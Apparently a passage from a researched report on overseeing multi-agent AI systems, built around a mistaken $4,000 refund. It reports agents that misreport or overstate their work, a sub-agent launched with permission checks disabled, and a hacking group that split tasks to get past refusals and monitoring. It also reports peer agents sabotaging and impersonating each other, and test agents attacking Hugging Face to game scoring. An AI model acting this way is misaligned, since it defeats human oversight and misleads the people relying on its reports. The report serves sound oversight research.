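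The signature lets the orchestrator confirm who wrote the summary and that nobody has altered it. In a dispute, the payment firm can't easily deny what its agent reported. But the signature doesn't show that a quality score of 0.87 is accurate, since the score is only the refund agent's assessment.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that the orchestrator must be able to trust the refund agent's checks, and suggest that a trusted third party certify the firm's monitoring process. Their scheme depends heavily on this certification, but the certifier would examine the process in general, not the report on a particular refund. An agent's behavior varies from run to run, and the firm may replace the underlying model after the inspection, so a certificate could soon be out of date. The firm also has an interest in a good report, because it chose the fraud checker and a failure would reflect badly on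 that choice.

Reports of faults can also get lost on the way up the chain. If each agent notices and reports a fault below it 90% of the time, independently of the others, a report will get through two links 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and four links 66% of the time. Real rates are unknown, and agents running the same model might miss the same faults, but the calculation still gives a reason to keep chains of attestation short.

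An attestation might not have caught the refund of 4000 either, because the payment firm's agent could have truthfully signed the statement "refund of 4000 completed". The company would need to require in advance that every payment attestation include the amount, the currency and the related invoice.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs for information that a firm cannot reveal. These mathematical proofs let others check that a computation was correct without seeing the data behind it. The payment firm could, for instance, prove that a refund had passed its fraud rules without disclosing the rules. Such a proof covers only the property that someone chose to test, so proof that the fraud check ran correctly would not reveal a mix-up between cents and dollars.

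### How much to record

Full records also carry risks. A trace of the billing case would expose the customer's messages and invoices to anyone with access to it. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR may limit what the company can store. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an outside agent's intermediate work can include trade secrets, and that exposing the agent's internal state may help attackers exploit it.

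The storage needed depends a great deal on how the software records each model call. In OpenAI's recorded session, the agents read 249,769 tokens and wrote only 2,699. Much of what an agent reads is the conversation so far, which it rereads at each step. A system that saves the complete input every time therefore stores many copies of the same messages. Saving only what is new at each step can preserve the same information in much less space.

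For systems in regular use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. The company's engineers could then use the tree to find slow or failing steps, while only a smaller group could open the invoices. The separate storage can also have its own retention period. Before saving anything, the company's code can remove details that investigators are unlikely to need, such as full card numbers.

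This arrangement also makes sampling less of a problem. OpenTelemetry advises toolmakers to run the code that saves content even when the system does not record the span. The company could sample its traces to save money and still keep the content of every payment. It would have to store the trace identifier with that content, because there might be no recorded span to hold the reference.

A sample of traces is probably enough for the billing agent, which only reads records. For the refund agent, the company should keep the amount and currency of each payment, the task that led to it, the report that followed, and the invoice data used to set the amount, for as long as a customer can dispute the bill. These records are far smaller than a full transcript of every agent, and they would be enough to trace the $4,000 refund back to an invoice in cents.

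## Checking a sub-agent's work

Good records let the company explain the $4,000 refund after a customer or an accountant notices it. To prevent it, a checker would have had to compare the payment with the invoice before the money moved. The checker can be a rule in code, a second model or a person, and there are five points in the chain where the company can place one.

| Point | Who can check | What the checker sees | What the checker misses |
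|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation message | A rule or a model | The task, and perhaps the user's request | Wrong facts the caller already believes, and whatever the sub-agent does later |
| Each action before it runs | A rule, a model or a person | One tool call and its inputs | Harm that builds up over several acceptable calls |
| Finished work | A rule, a model or a person | The state of the files, accounts or databases | How the agent got there |
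| Report | The orchestrator or a separate model | The sub-agent's text, and the trace if available | Without the trace, anything the sub-agent left out |
| Final answer | A model or the user | What the orchestrator tells the user | Problems that no report passed up |

A rule that every refund task must name a currency would have stopped the orchestrator's message, "Refund 4000 to the card on file". A model that compared it with the billing agent's report would probably have approved the message, because both contain the same number. A rule could also compare the amount with the duplicate charge on the invoice before payment. A person asked to approve "pay 4000" would need to see the invoice to check the amount.

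A check on the finished work would find a $4,000 payment against a $40 charge, but only after the money had gone. This kind of check suits work that people can undo, such as edits to files that keep their earlier versions. The refund agent's report, "Refund of 4000 paid", is true, so comparing it with the agent's actions would not reveal the mistake. The customer is the last check, and will notice the mistake if the orchestrator writes "we have refunded $4,000" but not if it writes "we have refunded the overcharge".

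### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a product that checks the message delegating a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's actions and its finished work. Agents can read and search files without going through a classifier. They can also edit files inside the project without it, because people can review those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of a sub-agent.

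The classifier is a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described. It works in two stages, the first of which gives a one-word decision and is biased toward blocking. If the first stage blocks the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because hostile text usually enters through them. When Anthropic's engineers left both in, the classifier got worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's request.

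With this design, the classifier can't check whether the agent took a detail from a real record or made it up, a drawback Anthropic accepts. In the billing case, it would receive the customer's complaint and a payment of 4000, but not the invoice in cents. It might block the payment because the customer never named an amount, but it couldn't determine that the right amount was $40.

Inside a sub-agent, the delegation message takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and Claude might tell a sub-agent to delete all the branches on the shared server. The deletion would look authorised to a classifier that monitored only the sub-agent. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, while the user's words are still available,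 and can refuse the delegation.

A sub-agent's launch settings matter as well as its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports very rare cases in internal use where the model started sub-agents with permission checks disabled so it could finish the user's task.

When a sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions before the result goes back to the orchestrator, because even a sub-agent with a harmless task may have read a web page that contained an attacker's instructions. If the classifier finds a problem, the orchestrator still gets the result, with a security warning at the top. The warning can't reverse anything the sub-agent has done, and the orchestrator has to decide how to respond to it. The review looks for dangerous behaviour, so a report that merely overstates what the sub-agent did could pass.

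The agent can keep running when an action is blocked. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff: share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
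| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% it misses is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

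An outside stress test of auto mode produced a much higher miss rate. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers built 128 scenarios that varied factors such as how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%, and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. It still missed 70% among the types of action that reach the classifier. As besthub.dev notes, this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so at least one person had already found each one objectionable. A classifier's miss rate depends heavily on how obvious the overreach is, so a company would have to measure it on its own refunds.

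### What a report leaves out

A sub-agent's report is a lossy summary, so the orchestrator can't reconstruct the sub-agent's work from it. Summarizing saves space in the orchestrator's context window, but the sub-agent has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. The billing agent left out "in cents", which seemed unimportant because every number it handled was in cents.

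A summary also doesn't show how thoroughly the sub-agent searched. When Claude calls Explore, Anthropic's built-in sub-agent for searching code, Claude specifies a quick, medium or very thorough search. It can take this into account when Explore reports "no other uses found". The user sees only Claude's final answer and may not know that the search was quick.

Agents also sometimes misdescribe the material they read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave a model a mathematical proof with one faulty step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated that step correctly without mentioning the change. Someone reading those reports would see a valid argument and have no reason to check the original proof.

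### How often reports are wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. It found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or that the records did not support. It also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and found that 69% overstated success.

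In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had skipped every command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had edited the program, so a check that only confirmed it had done some work would have passed.

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents report that a job is unfinished. They planted defects in sets of files, such as the code of a payment service, and asked 12 models to review the files. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80% of those runs, the final answer either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Claude Opus 5, for example, reported in one run that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". It had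 opened 175 and missed a defect in one of the other 46.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Those that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

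In a controlled test of delegation, six models did the same reviews 600 times without sub-agents and 600 times with instructions to use them.

| Measure | Without sub-agents | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
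| Misleading answers, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading answers, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasise that incomplete reviews became more misleading with sub-agents. The last row, derived from their figures, shows that misleading answers nevertheless became less common overall, because delegation left fewer gaps to hide. But the number of answers that disclosed a gap also fell, from 66 to 12. Sub-agents may have skipped files without reporting it, leaving the orchestrator with no record of a gap to disclose. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been the hardest.

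Agents also hide tool failures. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. When the tool for reading a file did not work, Kimi K2 gave an answer without mentioning the failure in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate on this task, 27.5%. Some agents that could not download a document wrote a fake one and analysed it. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced this behaviour only a little.

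These models are now old, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than its earlier models did. But Guo and colleagues also found that strict output formats made concealment more frequent, perhaps because an agent that must fill in a field has no place to write that it failed. A developer who wants the billing agent to return its findings in fixed fields should still take the simple precaution of including a field for what the agent could not establish.

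*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the closest evidence to the billing case. It examines 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had done what the customer needed. The agent failed in 1,730 of them. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, it still told the customer it had succeeded, sometimes confirming refunds that did not exist.

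In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, the figure was only 3% (15 of 442 failures). Advani suggests that the possibility of a check discouraged false claims, but notes that other differences between the tasks could explain the result. Either way, it would be worthwhile to give customers a page that shows refunds directly from the payment system, so they can check the orchestrator's answer.

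### When the orchestrator believes the report

Most of these studies concern reports to people. A user can test a report, for example by restarting a server, and complain if it is wrong. An orchestrator often has neither the tools nor a reason to test what it reads. Claude Code's report header and output scan deal with a report's authority, so they don't help check its accuracy.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that the model, when it directs other agents, can relay their claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic gives no rate, and said it planned to study such settings. In its card for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic still describes its automated audit's coverage of multi-agent scenarios as relatively thin.

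Other experiments support this. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, orchestrators often kept relying on a harmful sub-agent after another sub-agent had contradicted it. In Ding and colleagues' tests, a sub-agent's failure often carried through to the final result. A caller can reduce the risk by asking for evidence it can easily check. For example, the refund agent could return the payment system's reference number instead of the word "paid", and the application could look that number up.

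### Warnings lost between layers

Ordinary warnings can get lost on the way up a chain just as signed reports can. If a fraud-checking agent below the refund agent notices that a refund is a hundred times the disputed charge, the warning has to survive in the fraud checker's report, the refund agent's report and the orchestrator's answer. If each layer again passes on 90% of warnings, independently of the others, this one reaches the user with probability

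0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

To deliver 90% of warnings through three layers, each would have to pass on about 96.5%.

The layers are unlikely to be independent if the agents run the same model. In a chain of reports, this can raise the share of warnings that get through. If every layer drops the same tenth of warnings, the other 90% get through, but the company will never hear about certain kinds of problem, however often they occur. The share can also fall below 0.73, because each agent rewrites what it receives. For example, "The refund is 100 times the charge" may become "the amount looks unusual", which the next agent is more likely to leave out.

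Shared blind spots do more damage when a company relies on several reviewers to catch what one would miss. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would all miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. But suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the faults each one misses are of a kind the model never notices. All three would then miss about 5% of faults, fifty times as many, and adding a fourth copy would barely lower that figure.

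### Independent reviewers

A reviewer should share as few of the sub-agent's assumptions as possible. The simplest step is to give it a fresh context window, which Cognition found worked best for its own reviewing agent. Anthropic's sample code reviewer for Claude Code can read and search files but has no tool for editing them, so it has to report faults rather than quietly fix them. The developer can also run the reviewer on a different model from the one that wrote the code.

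Using a different model as the checker also guards against another bias. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when its instructions attributed them to Claude. Leaving out the attribution would remove that effect, but two copies of a model would still have the same gaps in their knowledge. Those shared gaps may be why corrections from a different model family worked better in Mao and colleagues' tests.

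The reviewer also needs the right material. Advani used several prompts to ask five models whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple program that counted words and phrases scored 0.83 on new tasks. It had been trained on labelled examples of the same kind of conversation, though, so a company would need to collect its own examples.

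Yang and colleagues got better results from a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, by changing its instructions. They gave it each report and the record of the work that led to it. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 80% on a measure that balances missed faults against false alarms. When they told it to check each claim against the record, using their list of common faults, it scored 93%. The test covered 419 programming reports, and the list also came from programming sessions, so the method might work less well on refunds.

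This checker relied on tool results, which auto mode deliberately withholds from its classifier. The classifier mainly needs the user's words and the action itself, because it decides whether the user authorised that action. A reviewer has to see what the tools returned to decide whether a report is true. This exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in those results, so it should not be able to make payments.

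Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the Opus 5 system card, along with access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked what the draft misrepresented or left out. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Anthropic had measurements on this, which a reviewer with only the draft could not have known.

### Human approval

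The obvious safeguard for a payment is to ask a person. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read them.

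Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands when approving an agent's requests. It gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, showed them one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. People who answer many similar requests stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

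The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than an employee handling real money. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout.

The two checks also failed together more often than expected by chance. People refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A person who clicks through every request therefore adds little as a second check.

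Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task.

One person who supervises several agents will probably do worse than these testers, each of whom worked in a single session. If five agents each ask for approval 12 times an hour, their supervisor receives more than 50 requests in the first hour. The requests come from different tasks, so the supervisor also has to recall what each agent is doing before judging whether a command makes sense. Many users avoid the interruptions by approving whole categories in advance, and 62% have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

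People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes a whole piece of work and arrives less often, though users may also reject plans because they want something different.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. To follow this advice without asking a person about every payment, the company with the refund agent could have its payment system approve small refunds that match a duplicate charge on an invoice and send the rest to an employee. Each request should show the amount and currency, the invoice and the customer's message, all taken from the company's records rather than an agent's summary. An employee who sees "$4,000" beside a $40 charge has a good chance of stopping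 the payment if they get a few requests a day rather than hundreds.

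## Whether a hierarchy is easier to oversee than a group of peers

In the simplest hierarchy, sub-agents communicate only with their orchestrator, whereas peers can message each other directly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) partly supports the hierarchy, reporting that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble dealing with long-lived peers that have their own goals. However, agents that work together efficiently can still be hard for people to oversee.

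### The arguments on each side

A hierarchy has fewer channels to watch than a group of peers. An orchestrator directing n − 1 sub-agents that cannot contact each other has n − 1 channels, whereas n agents that can all message each other have n(n − 1)/2. For three agents, that is 2 channels compared with 3, and for nine agents, 8 compared with 36. Every channel in a one-layer hierarchy also connects to the orchestrator, so its transcript contains every task and report, and two sub-agents cannot settle anything between themselves without the orchestrator reading it.

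The customer also deals with a single agent, whereas three peers might give three different answers. If the refund is wrong, an investigator can start with the orchestrator, which chose the refund agent, wrote its task and accepted its report.

However, the orchestrator is a single point of failure. If it misreads the customer's message, every sub-agent gets a task based on the misreading, and none of them has the original message to check it against. *From Spark to Fire* describes experiments in which researchers planted a small error in the first agent's instructions. In chains of agents, the error spread from one agent to the next.

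*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models each contact with a misled agent as another chance to adopt the error. Suppose that chance is 30%. A peer with three misled neighbours then adopts the error with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In a hierarchy, an error that starts in one sub-agent has to pass through the orchestrator to reach another, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. An error that starts in the orchestrator reaches each sub-agent with probability 30%, and there may be many sub-agents. A hierarchy therefore contains errors from sub-agents better than errors from the orchestrator.

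In a hierarchy, warnings also have to pass through the orchestrator to reach the customer or the company, so a warning that gets lost on the way up reaches neither. A peer could contact either of them directly.

Calling an agent a tool can hide how much it does, and each sub-agent receives only its own part of the job, so a monitor that checks one agent at a time can miss harm that is recognisable only in the whole. Attackers have exploited this. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage. The group had Claude split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and give them to sub-agents. This got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

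### How errors spread

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five arrangements, giving each the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming, which gave 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

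| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error score from traces | Answers that omitted needed context | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2% | Not applicable |
| Independent agents, answers simply joined together | 37.0% | 17.2 | 24.1% | 0% |
| Peers that debate and reach a consensus | 47.7% | 7.8 | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | 46.3% | 4.4 | 8.3% | 1.8% |
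| Orchestrator, with some messages between sub-agents | 45.2% | 5.1 | Not given | 12.4% |

The error scores strongly favour the orchestrator, but they are hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues define the score as the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, yet independent agents, which do not coordinate, have by far the highest score. Each arrangement also has one fixed score, so the scores cannot show whether errors spread differently in finance and in programming.

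A simpler measure is each arrangement's failure rate divided by a single agent's. Based on the success rates in the table, this ratio is 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for the orchestrator with sub-agents and 0.98 for peers. Kim and colleagues report a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, which doesn't match their averages, but both sets of figures are far below 17. Once they controlled for other features of the arrangements, the error score by itself did not predict performance (p = 0.66).

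The experiment gives good reason to have some agent compare the others' work, but much weaker reason to make that agent an orchestrator. Peers and orchestrators both had a numerical error rate of 18.3%, compared with 23.2% for independent agents. These errors include mistakes in converting units, such as the mix-up between cents and dollars. When an orchestrator's sub-agents could also message each other, the rate rose to 26.4%.

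In tests by Kim and colleagues, the task affected success rates more than the choice between a hierarchy and a group of peers did. In financial analysis, a single agent solved 35% of tasks, peers 61% and an orchestrator with sub-agents 63%. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, a single agent solved 57%, peers 33% and the orchestrator 28%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and each trial used only about 4,800 tokens of reasoning, so the results may not hold for agents that now work for hours. The tests measured whether the answers were right, but not whether a person could find out why one was wrong.

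Anthropic's experiments test the orchestrator's position more directly. In each run, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four other agents. One of the four lied at a fixed rate, and the deciding agent was not warned that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could identify the liar from contradictions between them. As the rate of lying rose across runs, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. How well an orchestrator checks the reports it receives therefore depends a good deal on which model is used.

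Peers have trouble with information that only one of them holds. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups running other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An orchestrator would have the same advantage only if its sub-agents included the decisive facts in their reports.

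*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that better models will not solve this problem, because groups of large models reach near-total agreement and rarely correct errors. This is partly because a capable model gives more persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. Anthropic's results suggest that better models do help. Groups of its most capable model, Mythos 5, did far better than the rest, although they still fell short of the single agent.

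### Responsibility inside a hierarchy

A chain can also fail because no agent checks the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running the same model. Each team was a hierarchy, in which a project manager divided the job among eight programmers, who could not message each other.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each set-up about 30 times and measured the share of sepsis cases caught.

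With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. So a model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on one task, poorly predicted its behaviour in a team on another.

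Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. All three were less common in Mythos Preview's teams than when it worked alone. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result could be due to chance. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the set-ups at random but only observed the behaviours, so even the 84% figure isn't proof that the behaviours caused the gap.

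The $4,000 refund has the same pattern, since no agent had the job of comparing the payment with the invoice.

The table shows how four changes to the team affected the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points relative to the unchanged team. The last column gives the single agent's result.

| Model | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
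| Mythos Preview | +54.2 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 | +59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 | +35.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 | +34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 | +0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 | +4.7 |

These changes can be compared directly because the model, the task and the nine agents stay the same. The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The safety document was a written specification that the manager gave every programmer. It did not lead agents to test more, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts. The safety lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, although on the news task they closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

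In one version, programmers had to report safety problems to the manager, who decided what to do. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task, perhaps because programmers cannot report problems that nobody has looked for. The manager could read the team's files but not edit them. Reviews by the manager, other programmers or separate reviewers were also unreliable, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole program.

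Letting all nine agents talk in a group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview but had no effect for Opus 4.6. This result is relevant to the claim that side conversations make agents harder to control, though the manager led the chat and everyone could read it, so it was closer to an open meeting than to private messages between peers.

Srinivasan and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of a hierarchy with a flat group, and neither was clearly better. Agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients, either in a flat team of eleven or in a team of twelve where a partner delegated through four managers. Another model scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7. With Opus 4.7 and instructions that stressed business goals, the flat team scored 0.81 below a single agent and the hierarchy 0.95 below. But many of the single agent's scores were missing.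 In the four scenarios with complete data, the hierarchy did better, scoring 0.51 below the single agent while the flat team scored 0.68 below. When a different model scored every run, the hierarchy did worse again, at 1.22 below compared with 0.74 for the flat team. The test is fair because the model and task were the same and the teams differed in size by only one agent.

In the consulting task, the remedy that worked was an ethics lead that was outside the chain of delegation and had authority over the whole team. For refunds, the employee who approves large payments could fill this role.

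### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people who need the same limited resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had their own agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages. The tests covered up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

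In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a token budget that was too small for all their computing jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team without messaging achieved 7%. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

These figures do not show that a hierarchy beats peers. The coordinator worked alone, with everyone's requests in one context window and no sub-agents to direct. Moving from the coordinator to a team changes the number of agents, splits up the information and gives each agent a different person's goals, all at once.

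Paliskara and colleagues came closer to testing hierarchy when they added a lead agent to the teams. The lead had no jobs of its own and directed the other agents, each of which still served its own user. Teams with a lead did better at every size than teams without one, even when the lead could only advise. Some of the improvement may have come from instructing the lead to maximise the total value of the work.

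The other settings suggest that clear rules can do much of a lead's work:

- Four programmers' agents had to merge corrections into shared code before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, against 92% for the coordinator. A lead that announced the order of priority and which change to drop raised the teams to 97%, but Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.
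- Agents for urgent patients had to find appointments at a full clinic. Stricter booking instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a coordinator without those instructions.
- Personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, letting only a lead confirm the order honoured the user's request in 47.4% of them, hardly better than rerunning them unchanged (45.5%). Software that blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%.

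The last case shows why a message log can mislead. In at least 94% of cases, the user's request had been sent to the agent that confirmed the order, but it was in that agent's context window at the time in only 47% to 67% of cases. An investigator with only the message log would conclude that the agent had ignored the user. The same could happen if a customer's new card number arrived while the refund agent was sending the refund to the old card.

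Good results for the group can also hide behaviour that users would object to. When GPT and Qwen agents shared the token budget, they stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a supervisor who looked only at total output would have preferred the agents that overrode other users.

### Peers without an orchestrator

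Anthropic tested what peers do when their instructions conflict. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the computer and disguised their own code as another agent's. Such disguises make oversight harder, because someone reading the logs may attribute an action to the wrong agent.

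Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some truces included a request for a person to decide. In several others, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest for the fastest version without consulting their users, and the losers gave up the task their users had set.

An orchestrator that received all three requests could have noticed the conflict before any work began. Anthropic did not test this, so the experiment shows how peers can fail but not that a hierarchy would do better. Appointing an orchestrator would also be hard if the three users belonged to different organisations.

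In another experiment, Anthropic did vary the hierarchy. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Some groups were told only to form teams, some had set roles, and some had a chief executive that assigned the work. The instructions made little difference. But all the games were poor, so a modest benefit from having a chief executive would have been hard to detect.

The most striking figures in favour of peers come from Anthropic's search for software faults. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and 15 software projects to examine, and another agent judged their findings. The peers found 266 faults, while agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21. But the peers used 27 million tokens against 6.5 million, and about half of their faults were outside the areas assigned to the lone agents. Anthropic judges that, within those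 areas, the two methods found faults at a similar cost. Only 12 faults appeared in both sets, so a company might gain most by using both methods.

The two methods differed in the amount of computing and the area searched as well as in communication, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of communication. Neither method used an orchestrator to assign tasks and collect reports, so the comparison also doesn't show whether a hierarchy would have found more.

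### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared store of software packages, which they turned into a message board. Between July 8 and 13, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

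Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

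The agents then created a hierarchy of their own. One agent that joined about ten hours after the board began took charge of much of the work and sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through another agent. The agents also invented rules for putting an action on hold or vetoing it, though one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal.

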